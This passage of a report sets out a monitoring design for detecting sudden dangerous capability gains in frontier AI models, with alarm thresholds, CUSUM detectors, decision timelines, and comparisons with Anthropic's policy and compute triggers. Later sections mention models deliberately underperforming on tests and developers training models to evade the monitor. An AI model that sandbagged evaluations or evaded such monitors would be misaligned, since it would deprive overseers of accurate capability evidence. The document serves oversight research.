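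Evaluators should report detection power separately for each size of capability gain. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reported results by outbreak size for the Solomon Islands' warning system, which detected 11.8% of small planted outbreaks and 40.5% of very large ones. A single average would have hidden how poorly the system detected small outbreaks. Each figure also needs a margin of error, which is about ±6 percentage points for a power of 80% measured in 200 independent runs. The margin is wider if the runs reuse the same votes.

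Replays can also reveal errors in the method before anyone relies on it. The team behind the Vaccine Safety Datalink first reconstructed what weekly monitoring would have shown in past years. The system found the known link between an early rotavirus vaccine and a bowel disorder. But it made an older whooping cough vaccine look safer than its replacement, contradicting earlier trials. Davis traces the error to a rise in recorded seizure rates, which probably occurred because the health plans had begun to collect more complete data. Once the team corrected for the trend, the result reversed.

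In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people month by month. Their sequential analysis signalled two known side effects, heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions, before the Korean regulator acted on them. It gave no signal for an intestinal condition included as a control because vaccines shouldn't affect it. These results are encouraging, although the researchers chose the outcomes with hindsight. A leaderboard replay can include a similar control by running the detector on a frozen reference model, where any alarm must be false.

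### What a replay cannot reproduce

A replay changes who won, but nobody reads the new answers, so it can't show whether voters would recognise a working exploit or whether safeguards would have blocked it. This makes the replay too optimistic about detection. The replay also keeps the old prompts. If a model really became an expert hacker, more people might ask it for exploits, and the rise in domain share would make the replay too pessimistic. The operator might also pair the improved model with different opponents. These errors don't reliably cancel.

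An evaluator who runs the comparisons can fill some of these gaps with a live test. For a few weeks, a stronger model secretly answers a chosen share of the prompts under a weaker model's label, and the analysts don't know when it starts. The test can use a harmless skill such as debugging. It checks the detector along with the prompt tags, the judges and the staff who have to notice the alarm.

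## Put the monitoring system together

A detector can pass every replay and still fail in use if nobody runs it at the right time or the alarm reaches someone who can't act on it. The design in this section is the author's proposal for a developer that works with an outside evaluator, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It covers training checkpoints, the decision to release a model, and the served system after release.

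Monitoring has to start before release, because a strong model can exist for months before the public can use it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes Anthropic's charts of three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on general capability. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. While the pause lasts, public ratings may not include any of them.

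### A proposal for three points of use

Before setting an alarm, experts must decide what pass rate on a private set of hacking tasks would mean that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. This is the weakest part of the design, because it depends on judgement and a few expensive threat simulations. Suppose they choose 80%. A gain of 241 points takes a model from 50% to 80%, so an alert level of 50% leaves room for one such gain between tests. A test of 100 tasks is noisy, so the alarm sounds at 42 solved tasks rather than 50. A model whose true pass rate is 50% would score below 42 only about 4% of the time (author's calculation, treating the tasks as independent).

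| | Training checkpoints | Release decision | Served system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 private tasks a week, safeguards off | 100 reserve tasks, safeguards off, then a test of the finished system | Three decisive comparisons a day for each ability, safeguards off |
| Detector | Pass rate and its weekly rise | Pass rate and domain residual | Two CUSUMs, for large and small gains |
| Reference models | The last release and two open-weight models | The same, plus earlier models for the forecast | A frozen copy of the system as released |
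| Alarm rule | 42 tasks solved, or 20 more than a week earlier | 42 tasks solved, or a score above the prediction limit | A CUSUM crosses its threshold and a second test confirms it |
| People to notify | Head of the training run and safety officer, the same day | Everyone who approves the release, and the outside evaluator | On-call safety officer at once, outside evaluator after confirmation |
| Next step | Restrict internal use and run a threat simulation within a week | Hold the release until safeguards are ready or a threat simulation rules out the danger | Restore the released version or tighten the safeguards |

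The weekly checkpoint test would catch a jump from 20% to 50% at least 95% of the time. It would usually miss a jump from 5% to 17%, but that model would need slightly more than two further gains of the same size to reach 80%. A model that stayed at 20% would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of three-month training runs. One that stayed at 35% would solve 42 tasks by luck about once in 11 tests (author's calculations), which is tolerable because a model that close to the alert level is worth examining anyway.

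A sharp fall in pretraining loss should prompt an extra test, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measured capability did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

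The release test uses tasks that the developer has never run on a checkpoint. When the forecast is based on eight earlier models, a domain score more than 3.1 residual standard deviations above the forecast triggers the alarm. Evaluators also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few solved tasks, in case it is underperforming on purpose. They then test the finished system with its safeguards on to learn what ordinary users could get from it. On release day, the developer freezes a complete copy of the system, including its tools and settings.

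That frozen copy becomes the opponent in all later comparisons. If nothing has changed, the current system should win half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a baseline. The copy also gives the developer a known version to restore after an alarm.

Ties don't count. If the copy solves a fifth of the tasks and the current system now solves half, the current system wins 80% of the decisive comparisons. If the current system still solves a fifth, only 32% of comparisons are decisive, so getting three decisive results a day takes nine or ten tasks a day.

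The CUSUM for large gains uses the simplified scoring from the earlier sections and raises an alarm at 12 points. It takes an average of 26 decisive comparisons to detect a rise to 80%. The CUSUM for small gains takes about 140 to detect a rise to 60%. If the evaluator monitors two abilities, the four CUSUMs together give about two false alarms a year. The evaluator confirms an alarm for a large gain only if the system wins at least 27 of 40 new decisive comparisons. Checking an alarm for a small gain takes about 260 new comparisons. False alarms would pass this second stage about once in 20 years (author's calculations, assuming independent comparisons).

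Daily comparisons are practical only where a computer can check the result, as with hacking and many AI research tasks. Laboratory skills and persuasion need human judges, so an evaluator would test those at each release and perhaps every three months afterwards.

Public ratings are an extra signal that is easy to collect, and this design uses them only to trigger a test earlier than scheduled. Any of four events should prompt an 18-comparison test the same day: an unusually high debut on Arena's agent or coding boards, a clear rise in a served model's rating on recent votes, an announced update, or an alarm from a fingerprint test. A flat rating should never delay or replace a test.

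### How long the whole process takes

Suppose a developer updates a served system without announcing it, and the update raises its win rate on hacking tasks from 50% to 80%. The total delay includes the wait for the next test and the time to collect results, confirm them and make a decision. For the table, the author assumed that confirmation takes three days, including a check of the logs and an expert review of some answers, and that a safety officer with authority to act decides within two days. The author calculated the other figures, which are also in days.

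| How the gain comes to light | Wait for a test | Collect results | Confirm | Decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily comparisons | under 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Fingerprint alarm, then a same-day test | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| A test every month | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| A test every three months | 46 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 52 |
| A test every six months | 91 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 97 |
| Overall Arena rating alone | under 1 | about 760 | 3 | 2 | about two years |

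With a test every three months, waiting for the next test accounts for almost nine-tenths of the average delay, so better statistics would shorten it very little. Monthly tests would shorten the average delay by about a month. A gain just after a quarterly test would go unnoticed for three months.

With daily comparisons, collecting results takes the most time. Running 20 decisive comparisons a day instead of three would cut the total from 14 days to about 7, with the threshold raised to 16 to keep the same rate of false alarms. It would also cost nearly seven times as much.

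A slow decision can cancel most of the time saved by fast detection. If the decision took 30 days instead of two, the total time with daily comparisons would triple from 14 days to 42. The developer should therefore decide in advance who may restrict the system and which restrictions they may impose without a meeting.

Outside confirmation took much longer in a recent case. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research, and published that view on 5 November, 113 days later. A hacking test should be much quicker to confirm than this difficult judgement about the pace of research, but the case shows how long the public may wait for a second opinion when the evidence is private.

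### How current rules compare

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use safety frameworks to set out when they will assess dangerous capabilities and how the results affect development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page in early December, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

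Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of either of two events. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The second is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models.

Those 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when the model gains the ability or when a test first suggests it. Anthropic could take two months to interpret an ambiguous result and still meet the deadline. In the proposed design, the clock starts when an alarm goes off, and temporary restrictions stay in place while people debate what the alarm means.

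The policy sets no numerical alert level below its thresholds. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, though it adds that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research. This flexibility is reasonable because a fixed test can become obsolete within months, but it also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to explain away a high score.

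Anthropic has tried firmer rules. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. That version also set a three-month interval between evaluations and a "6x scaling buffer" to leave a margin as models grew. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

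The company also reported that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about the buffer. It saw little risk in this because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed a model to keep its existing protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation of its misalignment analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

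A model reaches the alert level proposed here when one more gain of a stated size would take it across the threshold. This does not require predictions about scale, but the evaluator still has to choose the size of the gain, and a gain of 400 points would exceed the margin. The largest past gains between tests would be a sensible starting point.

State law leaves much of the testing to developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since taken a similar approach. According to the report, California must still decide, among other things, how detailed company frameworks should be. For now, how often a developer tests for a sudden gain probably depends more on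 its own framework than on state law.

### Why compute triggers miss better algorithms

A regulator can also decide which models need attention by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train them. Developers can estimate this count before training starts, and it doesn't depend on which tests someone chooses. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers.

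Kaplan's December 2026 paper on measuring capabilities gives the strongest evidence against relying on such a limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家 also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because regulation relied solely on the 10^26 threshold.

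Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year, the rate in a worked example in Anthropic's policy. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Lowering the trigger tenfold would postpone the problem by only about two years (author's calculation).

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can greatly raise capability with little extra compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1-high probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. An addition that small would barely affect a trigger based on total compute. Epoch AI also warned that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

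A limit on pretraining loss would miss these gains too. Radar Digital and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report these scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI:

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

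These comparisons are rough because the evaluation settings varied between models. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to dismiss as a difference in settings. A developer that stopped testing because the loss was steady could miss a gain of that size.

Kaplan doesn't conclude that compute is irrelevant, and some of Anthropic's models may still exceed the older limit. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another commenter pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations.

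The lower limit also has critics. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the rule could burden smaller developers and help richer rivals. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed limit. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests the gap is much smaller for most Claude models. Limiting the rule to large developers would also address part of Sacks's objection.

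*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter, which is still reasonable. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers must run a monitoring system. But the regulator needs triggers more closely tied to capability to decide when those developers should test, such as a new training stage, better tools, a jump on a general index or wider internal use. Kaplan's proposal similarly combines tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

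### What outside evaluators can do

An evaluator with only public access can run private tasks through the public interface, watch for changes with fingerprint tests and follow public ratings. These methods show only what an ordinary user can obtain from the model. The evaluator also can't keep a frozen copy of a closed model, but can partly make up for this by saving its answers to several hundred tasks on release day. Judges can later compare the saved answers with new ones without knowing which are which. If the system hasn't changed, the new answers should win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. This check works only on tasks with saved answers, and each use shows those tasks to the developer again.

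A leaderboard's logged comparisons add the prompts, answers, dates and results of past contests, though still only for the system with its safeguards on. The evaluator can use them to tag the relevant votes, refit old votes under new rules and plant artificial gains. If hacking decides 1% of votes and every voter can judge the answers, the CUSUM for large gains would need about 2,600 votes on the changed model, or a little over two weeks at 1,100 votes a week. If only a third of voters can judge the answers, the observed win rate is only 60%, and the CUSUM for small gains would need about 14,000 votes, or 13 weeks (author's calculations).

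An evaluator with access to internal checkpoints can test the ability before release, remove the safeguards and check for deliberate underperformance. Access to staff and documents also helps. For an earlier Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Good access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In its October assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the public case is incomplete, even though they can't check it themselves.

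Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research and omits information important for judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a public or private review. The company must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to its board. It asks for public comments within 30 days, so a review that ran on schedule could appear 37 days after the board received the report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

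Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. If Anthropic carries out the plan, the evaluators could run the checkpoint tests themselves instead of reviewing the results months later.

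### Cost, leaks, gaming and easy tests

Daily monitoring of two abilities needs about 38 task attempts a day, including those by the frozen copy. At a hypothetical $10 per attempt, this would cost about $137,000 a year, excluding task writing and staff. Running 20 decisive comparisons a day would cost about $910,000 a year. In the earlier example, where a real gain comes once in 100 weeks and each week of delay does $500,000 of harm, the faster detection would prevent about $260,000 of harm a year (author's calculations). That is less than the added cost, so the cheaper schedule is better in this case, but a much more harmful ability would justify the faster one.

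Leaked tasks can set off the alarm, because a current system that has trained on them starts to beat the frozen copy, which can't learn. The confirming test uses reserve tasks, where this advantage should mostly disappear. If it does, the evaluator knows the old tasks have leaked and can replace them.

A developer may also tune its models to evade the monitor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover make this objection to limits on pretraining loss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a limit on loss. Kaplan's more practical concern is that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

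If the alarm is set at 42 solved tasks, a developer will be similarly tempted to release a model that solves 41. The outside evaluator should therefore hold the reserve tasks and choose which ones to use without telling the developer. A developer could still train a model to fail at anything that resembles a hacking test. Comparing the model's test results with its success on ordinary security work would expose a crude attempt but might not expose a careful one. This objection is the hardest to answer and a strong reason to give outsiders access to checkpoints.

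Fixed tests also become too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. An evaluator should start writing harder tasks when the best model solves 30% of the current set, because two gains of 241 points would take that model to 87% (author's calculation). The evaluator should then run the reference models on both the old and new sets for a while to work out the matching alert level on the new tasks.

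### Checklist for judging an existing system

1. Which dangerous ability does the system monitor, and what result on a named test would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold?
2. What share of the comparisons depends on that ability? At 1%, even a very large gain will barely move an overall rating.
3. Do evaluators test the model without safeguards, with good tools and with several attempts at each task?
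4. Which reference models do they use, and could anyone change those models or their settings without the evaluators knowing?
5. What is the longest possible gap between tests, both during training and after release?
6. Which events trigger an extra test? Training compute alone is not enough.
7. How large a gain could occur between tests without taking a model from just below the alert level to the danger threshold?
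8. How many false alarms does the whole system produce in a year, counting every model and every ability?
9. What proportion of planted gains did it detect, at each size, and after how long?
10. Who can restrict the model after an alarm, and how many days may they take to decide?
11. Can an outside evaluator see the evidence, choose some of the tests and publish a disagreement?
12. How well does the best current model score, and are harder tasks ready?
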